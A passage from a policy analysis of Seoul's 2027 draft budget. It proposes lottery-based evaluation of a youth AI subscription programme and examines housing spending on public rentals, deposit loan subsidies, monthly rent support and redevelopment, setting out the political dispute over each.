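Seoul could answer many of these questions itself by drawing lots for the places left after serving the priority groups. If 86.7% of its million or more residents aged 19 to 29 applied, as the August survey implies, the city would have at least 867,000 applicants for 500,000 places. Far fewer people usually apply for a programme than say they will, but applicants may still outnumber places.

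The city would need to collect facts before the draw, including each applicant's family income, current work or study, and any AI subscription they already pay for. It should also publish in advance which results it will look at, so that nobody can later report only the favorable ones.

| Question | What to measure | Where the data would come from |
|---|---|---|
| Do people use the subscription? | Active days a month and the kinds of task | Account records, with consent |
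| Does it replace private spending? | What winners and losers of the draw pay for AI themselves | Short surveys of both groups |
| Do skills improve? | One work task done with AI and a similar one without | A test for a sample of each group |
| Do prospects improve? | Time to a first job, pay and type of contract | Employment insurance records, with consent |
| Does the gap between rich and poor narrow? | All of the above, by family income | Application forms |

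The main comparison should be between everyone who won a place and everyone who lost the draw, whether or not they used AI. Comparing only active users with the rest would mislead, because active users are probably more motivated and might have found jobs sooner anyway. The city can still estimate the benefit to users by dividing the difference in employment between winners and losers by the difference in paid use. If 60% of winners actually use a paid service and 20% of losers buy one for themselves, the draw has raised paid use by 40 percentage points. A two-point difference in employment would then imply a gain of about five points for those who used a paid service because they won.

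That calculation assumes that winning affects employment only through the subscription, which would be false if winners also received the courses. The city could separate the effects of the subscription and the courses by drawing four smaller groups of perhaps 10,000 people each. One would get a subscription, another training with free AI tools, a third a subscription and training, and the last neither. Testing 1,000 people from each group would be enough to detect a difference in skills about half the size of the gain in Sierra Leone. If training with free tools worked as well as training with paid ones, the city could stop buying subscriptions.

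This smaller trial would not depend on the discount that Oh says the council lost. Subscriptions for the 20,000 people who needed them would cost about 6.4 billion won a year even at $20 a month, well within the 26.6 billion won in the draft. The trial would also give the council results to consider before it paid for half a million places.

The priority groups would receive places without a draw, so the city would need a different way to evaluate the program for them. It could randomly assign half of them to start in January and half in July, then compare the two halves after six months. Some people with the strongest claim to help would have to wait, and six months is too short to learn much about careers. But the city would at least learn whether they use the service, which is the more uncertain question for people who live in isolation or spend their days caring for a relative.

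Comparing winners and losers of a simple draw will exaggerate the programme's benefit if winners take jobs that losers would otherwise have had. To measure this effect in France, Crépon and colleagues (2013) tested job-search help for educated young people who were out of work. In *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, they describe varying the share of job seekers who received help across 235 local areas. Those who got help were more likely to have a stable job after eight months, but the gain faded, and it came partly from taking jobs that those without help would otherwise have had. Seoul's 25 districts are too closely connected to work as separate job markets. The city could instead vary the share of winners by field, giving places to most applicants in accounting and few in design, for example, and check whether accounting applicants who missed out did unusually badly.

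The trial would have to be large, because the programme could be worth its cost even if it helped very few people. At 53,200 won a person, raising employment by one percentage point would cost about 5.3 million won for each extra person in work, roughly half what the city plans to spend on training one AI specialist. If about 60% of applicants would have found work anyway, detecting a change that small would take some 38,000 people in each group. A pilot with 1,000 people in each could reliably detect only an effect of six points or more, so a disappointing result would not prove that the subscriptions had failed. Seoul could run the larger trial cheaply if it asked every applicant for permission to consult their employment records. With the same permission, it could check after five or ten years whether an early gap in access lasts.

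## What the housing money would buy

Seoul proposes to spend 2.5094 trillion won on housing in 2027, with about 45% going to public rental homes. The sums below come from 김, except the one for rent support, which is estimated from the number of recipients and the payment they received in 2025.

| Measure | Money in the 2027 draft | What the city expects |
|---|---|---|
| Public rental homes | 1.1228 trillion won | 27,200 homes, against 25,274 in 2026 |
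| Monthly rent support for young people | Up to about 76.8 billion won | 32,000 recipients, against 23,000 |
| Interest on deposit loans | 75.8 billion won | Cheaper loans for newlyweds and young people |
| Small-scale renewal | 12.3 billion won | Faster rebuilding of low-rise neighbourhoods |
| Fast-track planning for redevelopment | 10.8 billion won | Projects that take 12 years, not 18 and a half |

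These items come to about 1.3 trillion won, roughly half of the housing total. Much of the rest is probably housing benefit, which helps poor households with their rent. The city lists livelihood, medical and education benefits under welfare, but not housing benefit. In August it planned to extend housing benefit to 364,000 households, 김 reported. 박 (2026) reports in *오세훈 시장, 서울 주거안정에 2.5조 편성···정비사업 단축·공공임대 확대* that the 2027 draft also widens help with estate agents' fees.

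### What counts as a new public rental home

The city would spend about 41 million won on each of the 27,200 homes, far too little to build a flat in Seoul. National funds, borrowing and tenants' deposits may cover part of the rest of the cost, and the city can spread its spending on a building over several years. A home can also count as "supply" in Korean housing policy without anyone building it.

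Seoul builds some public rentals, buys others and gets some from private redevelopment. In August it asked for 13 billion won to buy more homes near stations. In September the city's housing company, SH, advertised 3,821 redevelopment rentals, according to Financial News' *SH Recruits Tenants for 3,821 Redevelopment Rental Housing Units* (2026). Under another scheme, tenants find a home on the open market and the city pays up to half of a deposit of 150 million won or less, to a maximum of 45 million won, Asia Business Daily reported in 2025.

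The headline figure of 27,200 homes, up 1,926 (7.6%) from 2026, combines new construction, purchases of finished homes and help with deposits. Of these, only construction adds to the number of homes in Seoul. Buying a finished home can lower its rent and reserve it for people who need it, and deposit help reaches a tenant within months. Because the figure does not give a separate count for construction, the council cannot tell from it how many more homes Seoul would have at the end of 2027.

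Young people may not share in the increase. 서울신문 reported in October 2026 that the supply of homes the city buys and lets to them had fallen by almost 60% a year on average since 2022. The city had also issued no new permits in two years for Youth Safe Housing, a scheme for rental blocks near stations that mix public and private flats. Officials blamed rising property prices, interest rates on developers' loans and building costs, and promised more homes in 2026. In November, the Democratic Party complained that funding for youth housing would fall in 2027. That could be true even if public rentals rise overall, because the 27,200 also include homes for other groups.

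Demand far exceeds any of these numbers. About 92,000 people applied in the first 2026 round of Happy Housing, a type of public rental, according to Herald Business' *About 92,000 apply for SH's Happy Housing units*. One applicant in his 30s, who had moved to Seoul for work, faced odds of more than 600 to one.

### Why the city pays interest on deposits

Many Korean tenants pay no monthly rent. Under a lease called *jeonse*, the tenant hands the landlord a large sum at the start, often more than half the value of the home, and gets it all back when the lease ends, usually after two years. The landlord profits from using the money during the lease. Tenants who pay monthly rent also leave a deposit, but a smaller one, and a larger deposit usually means lower rent.

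Few people in their twenties have such a sum, so they borrow it and pay interest instead of rent. Asia Business Daily's *From Monthly Rent to Moving Costs* describes the city's scheme for young people, which supports loans of up to 200 million won, covering up to 90% of the deposit, with a 2% interest subsidy. A tenant who needs a 200 million won deposit could borrow 180 million. If the bank charges 4%, the interest is 600,000 won a month, and the city pays half.

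That is more generous than the rent support, but the tenant still has to come up with 20 million won and find a bank willing to lend. The 75.8 billion won in the draft would cover about 21,000 loans of this size for a year, or more if people borrow less. Newlyweds may have different terms. In March 2026 the city said it would raise the income limit for young borrowers from 40 million to 50 million won a year, according to Asia Business Daily's *An Additional 25,000 Units on Top of the Existing 49,000 Homes* (2026).

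However, deposit leases are becoming harder to find. Monthly rent accounted for 51.0% of apartment leases in Seoul in the first nine months of 2026, up from 43.7% a year earlier (나, 2026, *서울 아파트 월세 과반⋯청년주택 빼도 중랑구 61.6%*). New and renewed deposit leases fell by 27.5%. 나 attributes this to fewer newly finished homes, tighter rules on deposit loans, more tenants renewing their leases, and a wider area where buyers must live in the homes they buy. Interest subsidies cannot help someone who can't find a deposit lease, so the city's rent support is likely to matter more if the trend continues.

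### How monthly rent support works

Under the rules for the 2025 round (서울시 (2025)), the city government paid up to 200,000 won a month for 12 months, or 2.4 million won in all, to people aged 19 to 39 who lived alone and owned no home. It excluded public housing tenants, people on basic livelihood benefits and anyone with assets above 130 million won. Each person can receive the money only once in their life.

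The city divided the 15,000 places by rent, deposit and income. The income limits are percentages of the median income that the government uses for welfare schemes.

| Deposit | Monthly rent | Income limit | Places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 million won | Up to 400,000 won | 120% of the median | 6,750 |
| Up to 10 million won | Up to 500,000 won | 120% | 4,500 |
| Up to 20 million won | Up to 600,000 won | 120% | 2,250 |
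| Up to 80 million won | Up to 600,000 won, with an exception for higher rents | 150% | 1,500 |

Under the exception, the deposit is converted into rent at 5% a year and added to the actual rent. For someone with a deposit of 30 million won and a monthly rent of 800,000 won, the deposit counts as about 120,000 won a month. The total of 920,000 won is below the ceiling of 930,000 won, so this person could apply.

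Three-quarters of the places went to the two groups with the lowest housing costs, a reasonable way to find people with little money. But the average studio rent in Seoul rose from 490,000 won in 2015 to 800,000 won by 2025, according to Asia Business Daily, so a tenant paying that much could compete only for the last 10% of places, however low their income.

For 2026 the city planned to open the scheme to single-parent families, childless newlyweds, victims of rental fraud and young tenants of Youth Safe Housing. The round began with a notice dated 30 April, and applicants still had to pass an income test, according to guidance on appeals from 서울시 (2026). The city has announced the number of recipients for 2027, but it usually sets the detailed terms in spring or early summer, after the council votes on the funding. The estimate of 76.8 billion won assumes that the payment stays at 200,000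 won a month for 12 months. Some of this spending may fall in the 2028 budget, because the 2025 recipients did not get their first payment until late October.

The rise to 32,000 people is also smaller when measured from 2024 than from 2026, at 28% rather than 39%. The scheme had 25,000 places in 2024, according to 서울시's *서울 거주 청년, 월 20만원 씩 1년간 월세 받는다…4.3.(수)부터 신청* (2024), before the city cut it to 15,000.

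### How many people miss out

About 1.15 million young households in Seoul rent their homes, so 32,000 places would cover fewer than 3% of them. Many of the others would not qualify because they earn too much or already live in public housing. Even if only one household in ten qualified, the city could help only about 28% of those eligible.

A smaller city scheme that refunds up to 400,000 won of moving costs and agents' fees gives a better idea of demand, because it has the same age range and upper income limit as rent support. In the first half of 2026, 17,602 people applied and the city chose 4,036, or 23%, according to *서울시, 무주택 청년에 '이사비·중개보수' 최대 40만원 지원* (김, 2026). More people might well apply for rent support, which is worth six times as much. If the moving scheme is oversubscribed, the city takes disadvantaged applicants first and then those with the lowest incomes, but for rent support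 it draws lots within each group.

The national government's rent scheme could relieve some of this pressure. In 2026 it paid people aged 19 to 34 with incomes up to 60% of the median as much as 200,000 won a month for up to 24 months, twice as long as the city's scheme (전주시's *2026년 「청년월세 지원사업」 한눈에 보기* (2026)). The government proposed raising the income limit to 100% of the median for 2027, according to 서울신문's *청년 공공임대주택 10.6만가구 공급…청년월세지원 소득요건 완화[2027년 예산안]* (2026).

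In 2025 the city did not let people draw its rent support and the national payment at the same time. If that rule stays, many low-income tenants under 35 would do better with the national scheme, which pays up to 4.8 million won in total. The city could then give more of its places to people aged 35 to 39 and to those with slightly higher incomes. The overlap that worries the budget committee's chair is therefore at least as real for rent support as for AI training. For rent support, though, it is a reason to change who gets the money, not necessarily to spend less.

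### Whether rent support helps

The city reports that 94% of recipients were satisfied, based on a survey of 5,125 people who took part in 2023. Few people would complain about receiving 2.4 million won, so the figure mostly measures approval. It might reflect problems such as late payments or a difficult application, but it doesn't show whether recipients saved more, moved to better homes or found work sooner.

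The survey also compared how often recipients fell behind with their rent before and after taking part. That is closer to what the council needs to know, but people in their twenties often find jobs or get pay rises over a year, so some would have caught up anyway.

Three recipients' accounts in a city press release suggest what the money can do. One recipient had moved to the city for a job and rented a room for 360,000 won a month, so the support would have covered more than half the rent. That recipient saved more and took up a hobby. The other two, a job seeker and a student whose father had retired, had more time to study. The city chose these accounts, so they may not be typical.

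The published case for the scheme still rests on recipients' satisfaction. The city could collect better evidence at little cost, because it already draws lots when applicants outnumber places. A year after a draw, officials could compare the savings, unpaid rent and moves of the applicants who won with those of the applicants who lost. The city had helped 114,000 people by the end of 2024, enough to detect even small effects.

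A rented home of up to 33 square metres in Seoul costs about 700,000 won a month, a third of what a full-time worker earned on the 2025 minimum wage, according to 서울신문's *서울 10평 이하 월셋집 주거비 70만원…최저임금 3분의 1 수준* (2026). The support would cover a little over a quarter of that cost. It is unlikely to push up rents across the city because so few tenants would receive it, but a landlord who knows that a tenant receives it could ask for more.

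The city's evidence for public housing is an SH survey of 1,708 households that left its long-term deposit leases between 2016 and 2021. They had stayed for more than eight years on average, and 72% had moved into a home of their own (Financial News' *Seven in 10 Households Leaving Long-Term Jeonse Housing Secure Their Own Homes* (2026)). Low housing costs probably helped them save. But buying a home is one of the main reasons to leave a cheap lease, and the survey left out households that stayed because they could not afford to buy.

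### Oh's case for private redevelopment

Redevelopment, Oh's main answer to the housing shortage, accounts for less than 1% of the housing budget. In a typical project, the owners of old homes form an association, replace the buildings with ones that hold more flats, and sell the extra flats to help pay for the work. The city controls planning and permits, and its 23.1 billion won for fast-track planning and small-scale renewal is meant to shorten the process. Private owners and buyers pay for the construction.

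Oh's case starts with the private sector's role in building Seoul's homes. Private builders accounted for 87.5% of homes over the past 20 years and above 90% in the last three, according to a city report summarised in August by 홍 (2026), in *오세훈 "공급절벽 책임은 與"⋯정부에 'LTV 완화' 등 재건의[종합]*. Redevelopment produced 63% of the apartments. Seoul has little empty land, so Oh argues that replacing old buildings with denser ones is the most realistic way to add homes.

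Oh blames the current shortage on the Democratic camp's decade running the city. Between 2012 and 2020 the city cancelled 389 redevelopment zones, which he says cost Seoul 430,000 homes. From 2016 to 2020 it designated no new zones for redeveloping old neighbourhoods. Projects usually take 13 or 14 years from designation to completion, so the gap would appear only now. President Lee says supply fell after 2022, when Oh was mayor, 서울신문 reported in September.

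The long delay makes Oh's explanation plausible, though 430,000 is probably too high an estimate of the loss. It seems to assume that every cancelled project would have succeeded, and if the city counted it the way it counts its current targets, it also includes replacements for demolished homes. The delay doesn't explain why the city has bought fewer homes for young people since 2022, because buying a building doesn't take 13 years.

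In July 2025, after a visit to Vienna, Oh said Seoul should stop depending only on deregulation and put public money into housing supply, according to the city government. He proposed a fund to help developers with land, construction and running costs. By March 2026, the city was planning to use the fund for loans of up to 14 years at a minimum rate of 2.4%, and aimed to add 5,000 homes for young people by 2030.

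### The case for other ways to add homes

Han Byung-do, the Democratic Party's floor leader, argued in August that redevelopment destroys homes before it creates them. He asked how many people would have to move out and how this would affect rents (곽, 2026, *민주당 "오세훈, 50만호 주택공급 약속하고 4.8만호 그쳐*).

Oh wants work to start on about 310,000 homes in 253 zones by 2031, but the city expects a net gain of only 87,000, or 39.2% more homes than the zones have now. The zones must therefore contain about 222,000 homes already, and about 72 of every 100 new flats would replace old ones. If builders emptied the zones evenly over six years, some 37,000 households a year would need somewhere else to live. The city accepts that people will have to move but says interest rates and the wider economy also affect rents. It plans to manage the moves with Seoul's districts and encourage other kinds of housing in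 the meantime.

Redevelopment still adds homes overall. In 59 projects finished over the last three years, the number of homes rose by 36.4%, or about 20,000. Oh says the expected net gain of 87,000 homes could grow to about 130,000 if the national government allowed redevelopment at 1.2 times the legal limit on density, according to iNews24.

The Democratic alternative relies more on public building. The national government plans to start 218,000 public homes across the country in 2027, according to Financial News' *Record 69 Trillion Won Budget to Speed Up Housing Supply* (2026), and wants to build on part of the Yongsan Park site in central Seoul. Segye Ilbo reported in August that the party backs youth housing at Yongsan and has challenged Oh to offer an alternative. Public land without housing is attractive because every home built there adds to the supply and no tenant has to leave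 first.

Oh objects that the Yongsan plan would use up green space that belongs to future generations. The site also has to be handed back and cleaned of soil pollution, so nobody can say when building would begin. Oh instead offered the site of a sewage works in the south-east of the city, which Democrats dismissed as impractical. Neither site would provide housing in 2027.

Jung Won-oh, the Democratic candidate who lost to Oh in June, had a quicker proposal, promising to raise the number of people on rent support from 20,000 to 50,000 (Financial News' *Jung vows to expand youth rent support from 20,000 to 50,000*, 2026). He also wanted 50,000 places in dormitories and shared student housing, and would have cut projects such as the Hangang Bus to pay for his youth housing plans (Asia Business Daily's *Jung Won-oh Vows to Prioritize Youth Housing by Cutting Wasteful Budgets*). Going from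 Oh's 32,000 rent support recipients to 50,000 would cost up to 43.2 billion won more a year on the 2025 terms.

The tenants' group Minsnail Union, which calculated the average cost of a small rented home, wants more public rentals and a cap on rents. Its best argument is that a tenant who spends a third of a minimum wage on housing cannot wait 12 years for redevelopment. A cap could take effect quickly and would cost the city little. But landlords might let fewer homes when tenants already struggle to find them, and a cap would not help people who have no lease. More public rentals would avoid that risk but require money and land.

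### Earlier targets and homes delivered

Han also attacked Oh's record. As a candidate in 2021, Oh promised 360,000 homes in five years, and after taking office he spoke of 500,000 new homes by 2030 through redevelopment. Han said Seoul averaged only 44,000 permits, 41,000 starts and 48,000 completions a year from 2022 to 2024.

The party's slogan that Oh promised 500,000 homes and delivered 48,000 compares a multi-year total with an annual average. Builders finished about 144,000 homes in the three years that average covers. Even so, 48,000 a year is only two-thirds of the 72,000 a year needed to meet the promise of 360,000.

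Completions are also a poor measure of a mayor's recent work. The city estimates that redevelopment takes 13 or 14 years, so projects finished in 2023 began around 2010, during Oh's earlier period as mayor. Starts depend more on current policy, though high interest rates and building costs also held them back. To start 311,000 homes between 2026 and 2031, Seoul would need nearly 52,000 starts a year from redevelopment alone, about a quarter more than the recent average for all types of homes.

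Oh's targets for public housing are smaller and easier to check. In March the city promised 74,000 homes for young people by 2030, of which 49,000 were already under way. By August 2026 it had supplied 7,108 homes under Mirinae, a public scheme for newlyweds, and it plans 17,500 more by 2030, according to Financial News' *Seoul Metropolitan Government to Release 17,500 More Mirinae House Public Housing Units* (2026). Voters could judge these promises well before 2030 if the city published yearly figures for permits, construction starts and households moved in, as a lawmaker asked it to do in October.

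### A lot for a few or a little for many

The housing schemes give each person far more than the Youth AI Growth Right, but they reach far fewer people.

| Support | Cost to the city | Number of people or homes |
|---|---|---|
| Youth AI Growth Right | About 53,200 won a person for the year | 500,000 people |
| Moving costs and agents' fees | 317,000 won a person on average, paid once | 4,036 people in the first half of 2026 |
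| Rent support | Up to 2.4 million won a person for the year | 32,000 people |
| Interest on a young person's deposit loan | Up to 4 million won a year | Not announced |
| Public rental | About 41 million won a home | 27,200 homes |

A rent recipient could get 45 times as much as an AI participant. The 53,200 won for each AI participant would pay for a little over two days in a small home rented at 700,000 won a month. Dividing the AI money among 500,000 tenants would achieve almost nothing, but the same 26.6 billion won could make a real difference to about 11,000 more people if it went to rent support, raising the number of recipients from 32,000 to 43,000.

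A subscription bought at a bulk discount could still be worth more to someone who uses it than the city pays for it. Rent support also has a weakness. It is awarded by draw, so one tenant can get 2.4 million won while another with the same income and rent gets nothing.
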